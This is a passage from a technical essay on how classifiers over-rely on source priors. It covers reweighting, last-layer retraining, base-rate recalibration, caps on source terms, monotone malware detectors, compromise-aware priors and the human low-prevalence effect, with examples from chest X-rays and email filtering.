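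Balancing can also leave a shortcut in place. Suppose that disease and one hospital's scanner both make an image brighter. Even with equal disease rates, detecting traces of that scanner can help a network predict disease, because the scanner may account for the brightness. In theory, this can happen when an image does not fully reveal its hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For that condition, the network's internal features were also least informative about the hospital, identifying it 93% of the time instead of 99%.

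### More weight for the groups with the most errors

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps all the data but trains the model to minimise loss on the group where it performs worst, rather than the average loss over all items. It does this by giving each group a weight and raising the weights of groups with high losses.

The effect of Group DRO depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the supplier's account is one group, a filter that scores all its messages at 0.21% has an average loss there of only 0.015, so Group DRO would give it little extra weight. If the supplier's malicious messages form their own group, their average loss is 6.2. The choice of groups may help explain a disappointing result in *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), which predicted antibiotic resistance at four US medical centres. The study treated each hospital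 as a group, without separating resistant from susceptible infections. At one hospital, the median AUC was 0.711 with Group DRO and 0.720 with ordinary training on the pooled data.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method, JTT, that does not need group labels for the training data. Developers train one model, find the items it gets wrong, and give those items more weight when training a second model. If the first model relies on the source, many of its errors should be conflict cases. But developers usually still need some group labels to choose the method's settings. *SAGE* (2026) collects results for a task on photographs of faces, where JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them.

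Group DRO and JTT can both fail if a network memorises the few conflict cases in its training data. Its loss on those cases is then almost zero, so Group DRO has nothing to correct and JTT has no errors to reweight. Strong regularisation and early stopping reduce this risk.

### Retraining the last layer and removing the source

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) sets out deep feature reweighting (DFR), which assumes that a network has learned the right features but combines them badly. A developer trains a network normally, then replaces only its last layer with a new one trained on a much smaller dataset that has equal numbers of examples from each group.

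Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the retraining data are better balanced than the original training data. When both sets had the same imbalance, retraining brought no improvement. The method also cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, got better results on several benchmarks by retraining on selected features from every layer.

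The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The supplier and one other sender, each with two outcomes, make four groups, so the supplier's 21 malicious messages would limit the set to 84 messages. If no one had recorded a malicious message from the supplier, DFR would be impossible.

A more radical approach removes information about the source from the network's internal features. Some methods penalize the network during training when a second model can predict the source from those features. After training, projection methods find the direction in which the features of items with and without the shortcut differ, then remove each item's component in that direction.

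Source traces may be too widespread to remove completely. Compton and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the four hospitals an X-ray came from using only the central 8 by 8 pixels, and it did so with 73% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing these traces can also remove signs of disease that are correlated with them. Like balancing, removal also discards any real difference in base rates between sources.

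### Results when conflict cases are scarce

Tests of these methods often use data with hundreds of conflict cases. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tried a harder setting. Most of their tasks had 800 training images. The misleading feature agreed with the label in 98% of these, which left eight images in each of the two conflict groups. The exception was a set of medical images of follicles, whose smallest group had 93.

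They also tested a method that creates new conflict cases by editing an image until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. In these trials, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images. Every method except the editing method received the correct group labels.

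| Task, and the misleading feature | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue; colour cast | 9% | 23% | 54% | 63% | 46% |
| Smiling face; watermark | 7% | 34% | 5% | 28% | 51% |
| Blond hair; sex | 38% | 36% | 39% | 39% | 52% |
| Follicles; follicle size | 48% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

DFR slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the hair task but did best on the follicle images, where it had far more examples to retrain on. It might have done better with separate data for retraining, because the researchers had to reuse images the network had already seen. Adding edited images most often gave the best average accuracy across groups, although it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36% on a second version of the tumour data.

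Choosing settings was also difficult because each conflict group had only two validation images, so a group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. An automatic tool for finding the groups produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. Group labels are easier to obtain for email than for images because mail filters usually have a record of the sender, but malicious messages from trusted senders are as scarce as the conflict images. A developer could create some by giving known phishing messages a trusted sender's name, footer and layout.

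### Converting a score to another base rate

Recalibration does not require changes to the classifier. If a score r assumes a base rate p, the score for the same evidence at a base rate q is:

new score = (q/p) × r / [(q/p) × r + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − r)]

The formula applies Bayes' rule twice. It divides the odds of the score by the odds of the old base rate to get the likelihood ratio of the evidence, then multiplies that ratio by the odds of the new base rate. The table applies the formula to two patients, one from a hospital with a pneumonia rate of 1% and one from a hospital with a rate of 34%, close to the rates in Indiana and at Mount Sinai. The new base rate is 10% for both.

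| | Patient at low-rate hospital | Patient at high-rate hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5% | 37% |
| Hospital's base rate | 1% | 34% |
| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Score at a base rate of 10% | 37% | 11% |

The ranking reverses because most of the second patient's original score came from the hospital. That patient's scan raised the risk only from 34% to 37%, while the first patient's scan raised it from 1% to 5%. After conversion, both patients start from 10%, so their scores differ only because of the scan evidence. Changing the common base rate would change both scores but not their order.

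But if the hospitals' base rates are real and still hold, the original scores are the correct risks. The second patient is then seven times as likely to have pneumonia, so a doctor who can examine only one of them should choose that patient. The converted scores instead compare how strongly each patient's scan shows signs of disease.

The same formula can also correct a base rate rather than equalise it. The filter started from the account's base rate of 0.21% and gave a request for bank details with an odd link a 2% risk. Replacing that base rate with the 20% rate for such requests raises the risk to the correct figure of 71%.

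The value of p must be the base rate already built into the score, which may differ from the rate in the training data, as *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) warns. The additive filter described earlier scored the same request at 9%, but it had already raised its score for all bank-details requests to about 1%. Converting from 1% to 20% gives 71% again. Converting from the account's 0.21% instead counts the type of request twice and gives 92%.

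*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates an implicit prior, the base rate consistent with a model's own scores. In a simulation with distorted scores, estimates of the new base rate became less accurate as calibration worsened, but stayed much closer to the truth than with no correction. Converting scores to a new base rate can't raise a score of exactly zero.

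### The chest-drain trial

Kina and Petersen tested recalibration on the chest-drain shortcut, where the drain corresponds to the source. In their training data, 75% of ill patients had a visible drain and 75% of healthy patients did not, so the odds of a collapsed lung were nine times as high when a drain was visible. The main experiment used 2,307 training images, 577 validation images and 100 test images from CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays. The test set had equal numbers of ill and healthy patients with and without drains.

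The method splits the validation images by whether a drain is visible and fits a separate curve to each group to convert the network's scores into probabilities. Ill and healthy patients have equal total weight in each group, so both curves assume a base rate of 50%. This removes the advantage a drain gave a patient's score but keeps the order of patients within each group.

They repeated each experiment ten times, using a DenseNet network trained on the X-rays and two existing medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, for which they trained only a final classifier. The table gives average AUCs. Agreeing cases are ill patients with drains and healthy patients without them, while conflict cases are ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them.

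| Method | DenseNet: agreeing | DenseNet: conflict | MedSigLIP: agreeing | MedSigLIP: conflict | MedImageInsight: agreeing | MedImageInsight: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary training, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| DFR | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DFR, recalibrated | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

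Recalibration more than tripled DenseNet's AUC on conflict cases but lowered its AUC on agreeing cases from 0.995 to 0.73. Recalibration could not have added information about the lungs, so the original scores must already have contained some, which the drain had obscured. DFR helped less, and its results varied widely between runs.

Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that pushes the average scores of ill patients with and without drains closer together, and does the same for healthy patients. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out equal averages when the scores are calibrated to different base rates for the two groups, but not when the groups share a base rate. For DenseNet, the penalty worked better than the other methods that change how the whole network is trained, including JTT and two that remove drain information. For MedImageInsight, one version of the penalty gave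 AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, slightly better than recalibration. On a second X-ray collection, recalibration did best, ahead of a method that needs someone to mark where the disease appears in each image.

After recalibration, the two existing models had a higher AUC on conflict cases than on agreeing ones. Recalibration may have overcorrected, so that a drain lowered a patient's score more than it should. Alternatively, a collapsed lung may be harder to see once a drain has started to re-expand it, in which case even a classifier that ignored drains would do worse on the agreeing cases.

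### What the trial leaves uncertain

Each AUC compares only about 25 ill test patients with 25 healthy ones, so a value of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. This margin is far too small to explain the rise from 0.23, but it makes the ranking of methods with similar AUCs uncertain. Repeating the training ten times does not reduce the margin if every run uses the same test patients.

The balanced test set also favours recalibration. If we pair every ill patient with every healthy one, a quarter of the pairs are conflict cases and a quarter are agreeing cases. In the other half, both patients have a drain or neither does, and recalibration leaves their order unchanged. DenseNet's overall AUC on the test set therefore rises by about 0.06. But in data with the same mix as the training set, 56% of pairs are agreeing cases and only 6% are conflict cases, so the overall AUC falls by about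 0.12. A developer who tested the method only on such data would probably reject it.

Whether that fall matters depends on why the base rates differ. A drain usually means that doctors have already found and treated the collapsed lung, so a classifier that recognises drains is little help with patients who still need a diagnosis. The supplier's routine mail, by contrast, really is much safer than mail from unknown senders, and scoring both at the same base rate would produce many false alarms.

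Using the method on a patient also requires knowing the patient's group. Most CheXpert images have no label for drains, so Kina and Petersen trained another network to detect them. It had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only images that it scored near the top or bottom of its range and discarded the uncertain ones, roughly four-fifths of the total, which a hospital could not do with its patients.

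Fitting the curves requires harmful examples from every source as well. A trusted sender may not have enough, and a new sender has none.

### Correcting for a new site

A simpler correction deals with a new site whose overall base rate differs from that in the training data. It applies one shift to every score:

log-odds of new score = log-odds of old score − log-odds of old base rate + log-odds of new base rate

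This is the conversion formula again, with the same p and q for everyone at the site. It assumes that the evidence has the same likelihood ratio at the new site and that only the prevalence has changed. It cannot change the order of the site's patients or the AUC.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested this correction on antibiotic resistance by training models on data from three hospitals and applying them to the fourth. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The correction reduced this error in 15 of 20 combinations of hospital and model, and the average across all 20 fell from 4.4 percentage points to 3.3. Across the five combinations where the resistance rate differed from the training data by at least three points, the average fell from 6.1 to 3.7. When they resampled the data to create a resistance rate of 40%, the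 correction reduced the median error from 20 points to 6.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the fourth hospital's actual rate in the test data. A real hospital would have to estimate it from earlier records or a pilot. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a pilot method, which chooses the shift that makes the average score in a labelled pilot group equal the observed rate, then tests the result on other patients. If an outcome takes two years to appear, the correction is delayed because the pilot patients can't be labelled sooner.

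*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to correct medical models, similarly finds that calibration methods work well when a model still ranks patients reliably, but cannot fix a change in how the evidence relates to the disease. A single shift also cannot correct a source prior that is wrong for only some items. The filter that scores a bank-details request with an odd link at 2% gives the same score to a routine message with that link. A shift large enough to raise the request to 71% would also raise the routine message to 71%, although the routine message's true risk is 0.1%.

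### Keeping the prior outside the model

Another way to control a prior is to store it separately from the model that reads the evidence. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior-as-Skill* with AI agents that learn the usual order of steps in a task, such as cooking a dish or using a website. An agent may then have to say which of two steps came first when some pictures of the steps are missing, or when someone did the steps in an unusual order.

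The PriorSplit method stores the usual order of steps as a table of counts. If step X came before step Y in k of n past examples, the table gives X a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of coming first, the same kind of estimate as in Jøsang and Ismail's reputation formula. If the model finds that both steps are visible, it answers from the pictures alone. Otherwise, it uses the table.

The results below are for artificial tasks and one 4-billion-parameter model. Each question had two possible answers.

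| Method | Accuracy with few or no pictures | Accuracy when pictures show an unusual order |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads pictures only | 51.1% | 98.3% |
| Table only | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| Usual order trained into the model | 69.1% | 83.8% |
| Usual order written in the prompt, no extra training | 70.0% | 9.1% |
| PriorSplit | 73.5% | 96.5% |

Training the usual order into the model helped when pictures were missing but made it more likely to contradict the pictures it did have. PriorSplit avoided most of that loss. Some of its remaining errors on unusual orders came from the check, which failed to detect both steps in 5.3% of the questions where both were visible.

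The table is also easy to update. For three tasks that the model had not trained on, the researchers added counts from examples without retraining the model. Accuracy with no pictures was 78.0%, compared with 51.2% for the model alone. Giving old counts less weight let the table adapt when the usual order changed.

Lin and colleagues did not test risk classification, where it would rarely be right to rely on only the prior or only the evidence. A picture that shows both steps settles their order, but an odd link only makes a message more suspicious. A mail filter would therefore have to combine prior and evidence. A content model would score every message at one fixed base rate, and the conversion formula would adjust that score using a table of current rates for each sender and type of message. If a criminal took over the supplier's account, staff could immediately raise its rate from 0.01%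 to 50%, and the score for a routine message with the odd link would rise from 0.1% to 91%.

This would work only if the content model gave a likelihood ratio close to 1 when it found no evidence. Lin and colleagues' model did not meet the equivalent condition, because it often gave confident answers without any useful pictures. As a result, accuracy with few or no pictures was only 54.7% when they added its scores to the table's. The content model would also have to ignore footers, invoice layouts and other traces of the sender. Otherwise, its scores would still include a prior about the supplier, which changing the table would not remove.

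## Decision rules that limit how much a good record can excuse

Most of the remedies in the previous section need harmful examples from every source, and a trusted source may have supplied none. A developer can instead limit in advance how much a good record can lower a risk score, or ask people to judge the cases where the record and the content conflict.

### A cap on the source term

Suppose a filter adds a content score and a source term, both in log-odds. A cap stops the source term from falling below −c:

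score = content score + max(source term, −c)

The source can then lower the score by at most c, so the filter flags any message whose content score exceeds the threshold by more than c, whoever sent it. With c = 2.3, a good record can lower the odds of harm by at most a factor of ten. If the threshold is 10%, the filter flags every message that would score above 53% on content alone.

A smaller c catches more malicious messages but raises more false alarms. The table uses invented figures for a million messages from a trusted source, 100 of them malicious. The content score assumes the company's overall rate of malicious messages, which is 2%. The source's rate is one in 10,000, so without a limit its record would divide the odds that a message is malicious by 204. The logarithm of the content's likelihood ratio is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 4.5 for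 malicious messages and −4.5 for harmless ones, which gives an AUC of 0.98.

| Most the source can divide the odds by | c | Malicious messages caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source ignored) | 0 | 83 | 19,500 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 57 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 27 | 160 |
| 204 (no cap) | 5.3 | 20 | 62 |

If the record is accurate, the filter does best without a cap. Capping the factor at ten catches 37 more malicious messages but adds about 2,250 false alarms. That is 61 false alarms for each extra catch, while a 10% threshold implies accepting at most nine. The cap protects against a wrong base rate, and it becomes worthwhile if the source's true rate is above about 0.07%, seven times its recorded rate.

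This cap works only if the source has its own term, so it does not limit what a content model infers from footers and invoice layouts. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, built limits into the classifier itself. During training, a solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that differs only in a chosen feature but whose scores differ by more than c. If it finds one, training continues under a constraint that rules that pair out. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

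With this limit, a detector of spam accounts on Twitter caught 86.0% of them and raised slightly fewer false alarms than an ordinary model, which caught 87.0%. The limit weakened a detector of spam links more. It caught 92.9% of them instead of 99.0%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. These results are for a loose limit, c = 8, which lets a single feature change the odds by a factor of about 3,000.

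The study also capped the effect of only those features that a spammer can easily change, such as the number of tweets. Account age and follower count could still lower the score without a cap, and a criminal who hijacks an old account gets both. The study therefore shows that developers can train and verify a cap, but it did not test one on a source's record.

Microsoft has applied a cap of this kind to email. Customers could list trusted senders, and Microsoft would deliver messages from those senders even when its filter judged them to be phishing. Saini (2021), in *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365*, explains that in December 2020 Microsoft began to ignore these lists for messages the filter rated as phishing with high confidence, as it already did for malware. Saini says the lists had been too broad and did more harm than good.

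Some customers wanted phishing messages delivered, to test their staff or to collect reported attacks in a mailbox for security analysts. Microsoft created a separate setting for these two uses before it stopped honouring customers' own mail-routing rules. Those rules had accounted for about 60% of the high-confidence phishing messages that overrides let through. According to Microsoft's *Secure by default*, administrators can still allow a sender after a false alarm, but that permission expires after 30 days by default. Trusted-sender lists can still let phishing through if a customer's mail first passes through another company's filter.

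Microsoft describes false alarms among high-confidence phishing verdicts as rare, but neither account gives their rate or the number of attacks the change stopped. Microsoft's decision shows that a large mail service can operate with a cap, but the claim that the cap reduces harm is still supported mostly by argument.

### Monotone classifiers

In a monotone classifier, harmless-looking additions can never lower the risk score, so the cap on how much they can excuse is in effect zero. This suits malware detection because attackers can easily add harmless code, but removing the code that does the damage may break the malware.

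In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues ran an early test on 1.1 million programs. They determined which way an attacker could easily change each feature of an existing detector. They kept features that were easy to change in only one direction, such as the list of files a program opens, and dropped those an attacker could set at will, such as the internet addresses the program contacts. They then trained boosted decision trees under a monotone constraint.

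Averaged over five test periods, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware and the monotone model 61.9%, both with about 1% false alarms. Part of this loss may come from the dropped features rather than the constraint, since the ordinary model used all of them. Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either model flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Its monotone model caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide those programs with any of the easy changes. Only the ordinary model caught the other 17%, and an attacker can fool that model with additions.

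Even this monotone model could give a source too much weight. It let a signature from a trusted company lower the score, on the grounds that attackers can remove such a signature but can hardly obtain one. It treated a program's reputation with the security company Symantec the same way. Monotonicity protects against false signs of safety, but not against a genuine signature or reputation that no longer reliably indicates safety.

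Microsoft went further in late 2018, when it deployed monotone models in its antivirus product. These models ignore all signs of safety, including trusted certificates like the one criminals used to sign the ransomware LockerGoga. They catch less malware overall than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both and combines their results. It reports that one monotone model blocks malware that nothing else catches on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the best field evidence for any safeguard in this section, but it comes from the vendor, which doesn't give a false-alarm rate or the total number of devices.

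Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that any detector that attackers cannot evade with a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably transformed features. The proof builds those features from the robust detector itself, so it does not give developers a way to find them without one. But some common features are clearly unsuitable. For example, an attacker can lower the share of suspicious words in a message by adding harmless ones, but this does not lower the count of suspicious words.

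More recent results show that how much detection performance a monotone detector loses depends heavily on its design. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) compared detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They simulated attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the detector, hid at least 95% of the malware that each ordinary detector had caught, except for one detector, where it hid 64%. No attack hid any malware from a monotone detector. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, without an attack.

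| Design | Ordinary | Monotone | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees (Incer and colleagues' method) | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| New design (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets scores each feature of an app separately on 200 scales and keeps only the highest value on each scale. It then adds these values using weights that cannot be negative. An extra feature cannot lower any of the maximums, so it cannot lower the final score. In the standard network, harmless features subtract from the total.

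Monthly retraining narrowed the gap between ordinary and monotone models. When analysts labelled 400 apps a month and the attacker's altered apps could be among them, the ordinary version of the new design scored 36.7 under attack, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The ordinary version scored only 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the altered apps were also unlikely to reach the analysts. The monotone guarantee is therefore most valuable when attacks go unlabelled, as attacks from trusted sources often do. It covers only additions, so an attacker who can rewrite the harmful code may still get through.

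### A prior that allows for a stolen account

A cap applies the same limit however likely it is that a source has changed. A more precise rule estimates that chance and updates it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an account's messages is normally harmful, that half are harmful if a criminal has compromised the account, and that the chance of compromise is 0.5%. The risk of the next message is then:

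0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.0001 = 0.26%

Now suppose someone logs in from an unusual place, which is 100 times more common for compromised accounts than for others. The odds of compromise rise from 0.005 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, and the risk of the next message rises to 17%. If that message has suspicious content with a likelihood ratio of 20, its risk becomes 80%. A filter with a fixed prior of one in 10,000 cannot use the login, because its prior doesn't allow for changes in the account.

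| Evidence | Fixed prior | Prior that allows for compromise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| Suspicious content only | 0.2% | 5% |
| Unusual login only | 0.01% | 17% |
| Both | 0.2% | 80% |

The chance of compromise also limits how much a good record can excuse. If that chance is 0.5%, the risk before any evidence cannot fall below 0.25%, however clean the account's past. At a threshold of 10%, content with a likelihood ratio of 43 is enough to flag a message, compared with 1,111 under the fixed prior.

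A company would have to estimate the chance of compromise, but a rough figure may be enough. If the true chance were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the message with both signs would still have a 33% risk. False alarms are a bigger concern. Suppose unusual logins occur on half of compromised accounts and 0.5% of normal ones. Among 10,000 accounts, about 25 compromised and 50 normal ones would show an unusual login. A filter with a 10% threshold would flag the next message from any of these 75 accounts, unless its content looked harmless enough to cut the odds of harm roughly in half. Asking the owners to confirm the login might be less of a burden than holding their mail.

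Medical statisticians use a similar idea when they add patients from past trials to the control group of a new one. Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust mixture prior in 2014, which *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* sets out as:

prior = w × vague prior + (1 − w) × prior from past trials

The weight w is the probability that the old and new data conflict. The vague prior treats every rate as equally likely, so estimates based on it depend almost entirely on the new data. As results arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever prior predicted them better.

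In the earlier example of the supplier's bank-details requests, finding two malicious requests in ten random checks raised the estimate based on the supplier's full record only to 0.23%. With a mixture prior and w = 1%, the same two findings raise the weight on the vague part from 1% to 82%, and the estimate rises to 21%. If all ten checks had been clean, the estimate would have stayed at about 0.22%.

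*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that the choice of w sets how quickly the analysis discounts old data that disagree with new data. In principle w expresses a belief, but *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that statisticians often choose it to keep error rates acceptable. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* calls the choice difficult because it depends on how relevant the investigators think the old data are. The case for using such priors in risk classifiers rests on argument and on simulations of clinical trials. The account example is a calculation, and a field test would need records of which accounts criminals had taken over.

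### Sending conflict cases to people

A filter can also send a conflict case to a human reviewer, but reviewers who rarely see harmful items tend to miss the few that arrive. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) first reported this low-prevalence effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate in their study rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%.

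Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as in volunteers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Part of the effect resembles a classifier adopting a low base rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and more often, which reduces both hits and false alarms. Lapses of attention also matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, linked most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

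Malicious messages would be rare even in a separate queue for conflict cases. In the cap example, limiting the source's factor to ten flags about 2,290 messages that the uncapped filter would pass, and 37 of them, or 1.6%, are malicious. If reviewers missed 30% of the malicious messages, they would catch 26. The 30% miss rate comes from searching images, so the rate for reading email could be quite different.

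*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies for missing rare targets that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding some targets more than others can also help, but that how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

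Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread known targets through the work instead of grouping them. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback. Students found more of the real targets with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

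The extra examples helped mainly with similar targets. When the students searched for two different letters, extra examples of one did little to help them find the other. A mail team that inserted known phishing messages into its review queue would therefore have to keep them similar to current attacks, and the practice might do little to help reviewers catch a new kind.

Evidence from working conditions is more limited. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, though a second reader costs more. Many countries require airports to project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards. According to Becker and colleagues, the main purpose has been to train and monitor staff, and it is still unclear whether the images directly help screeners find real weapons.
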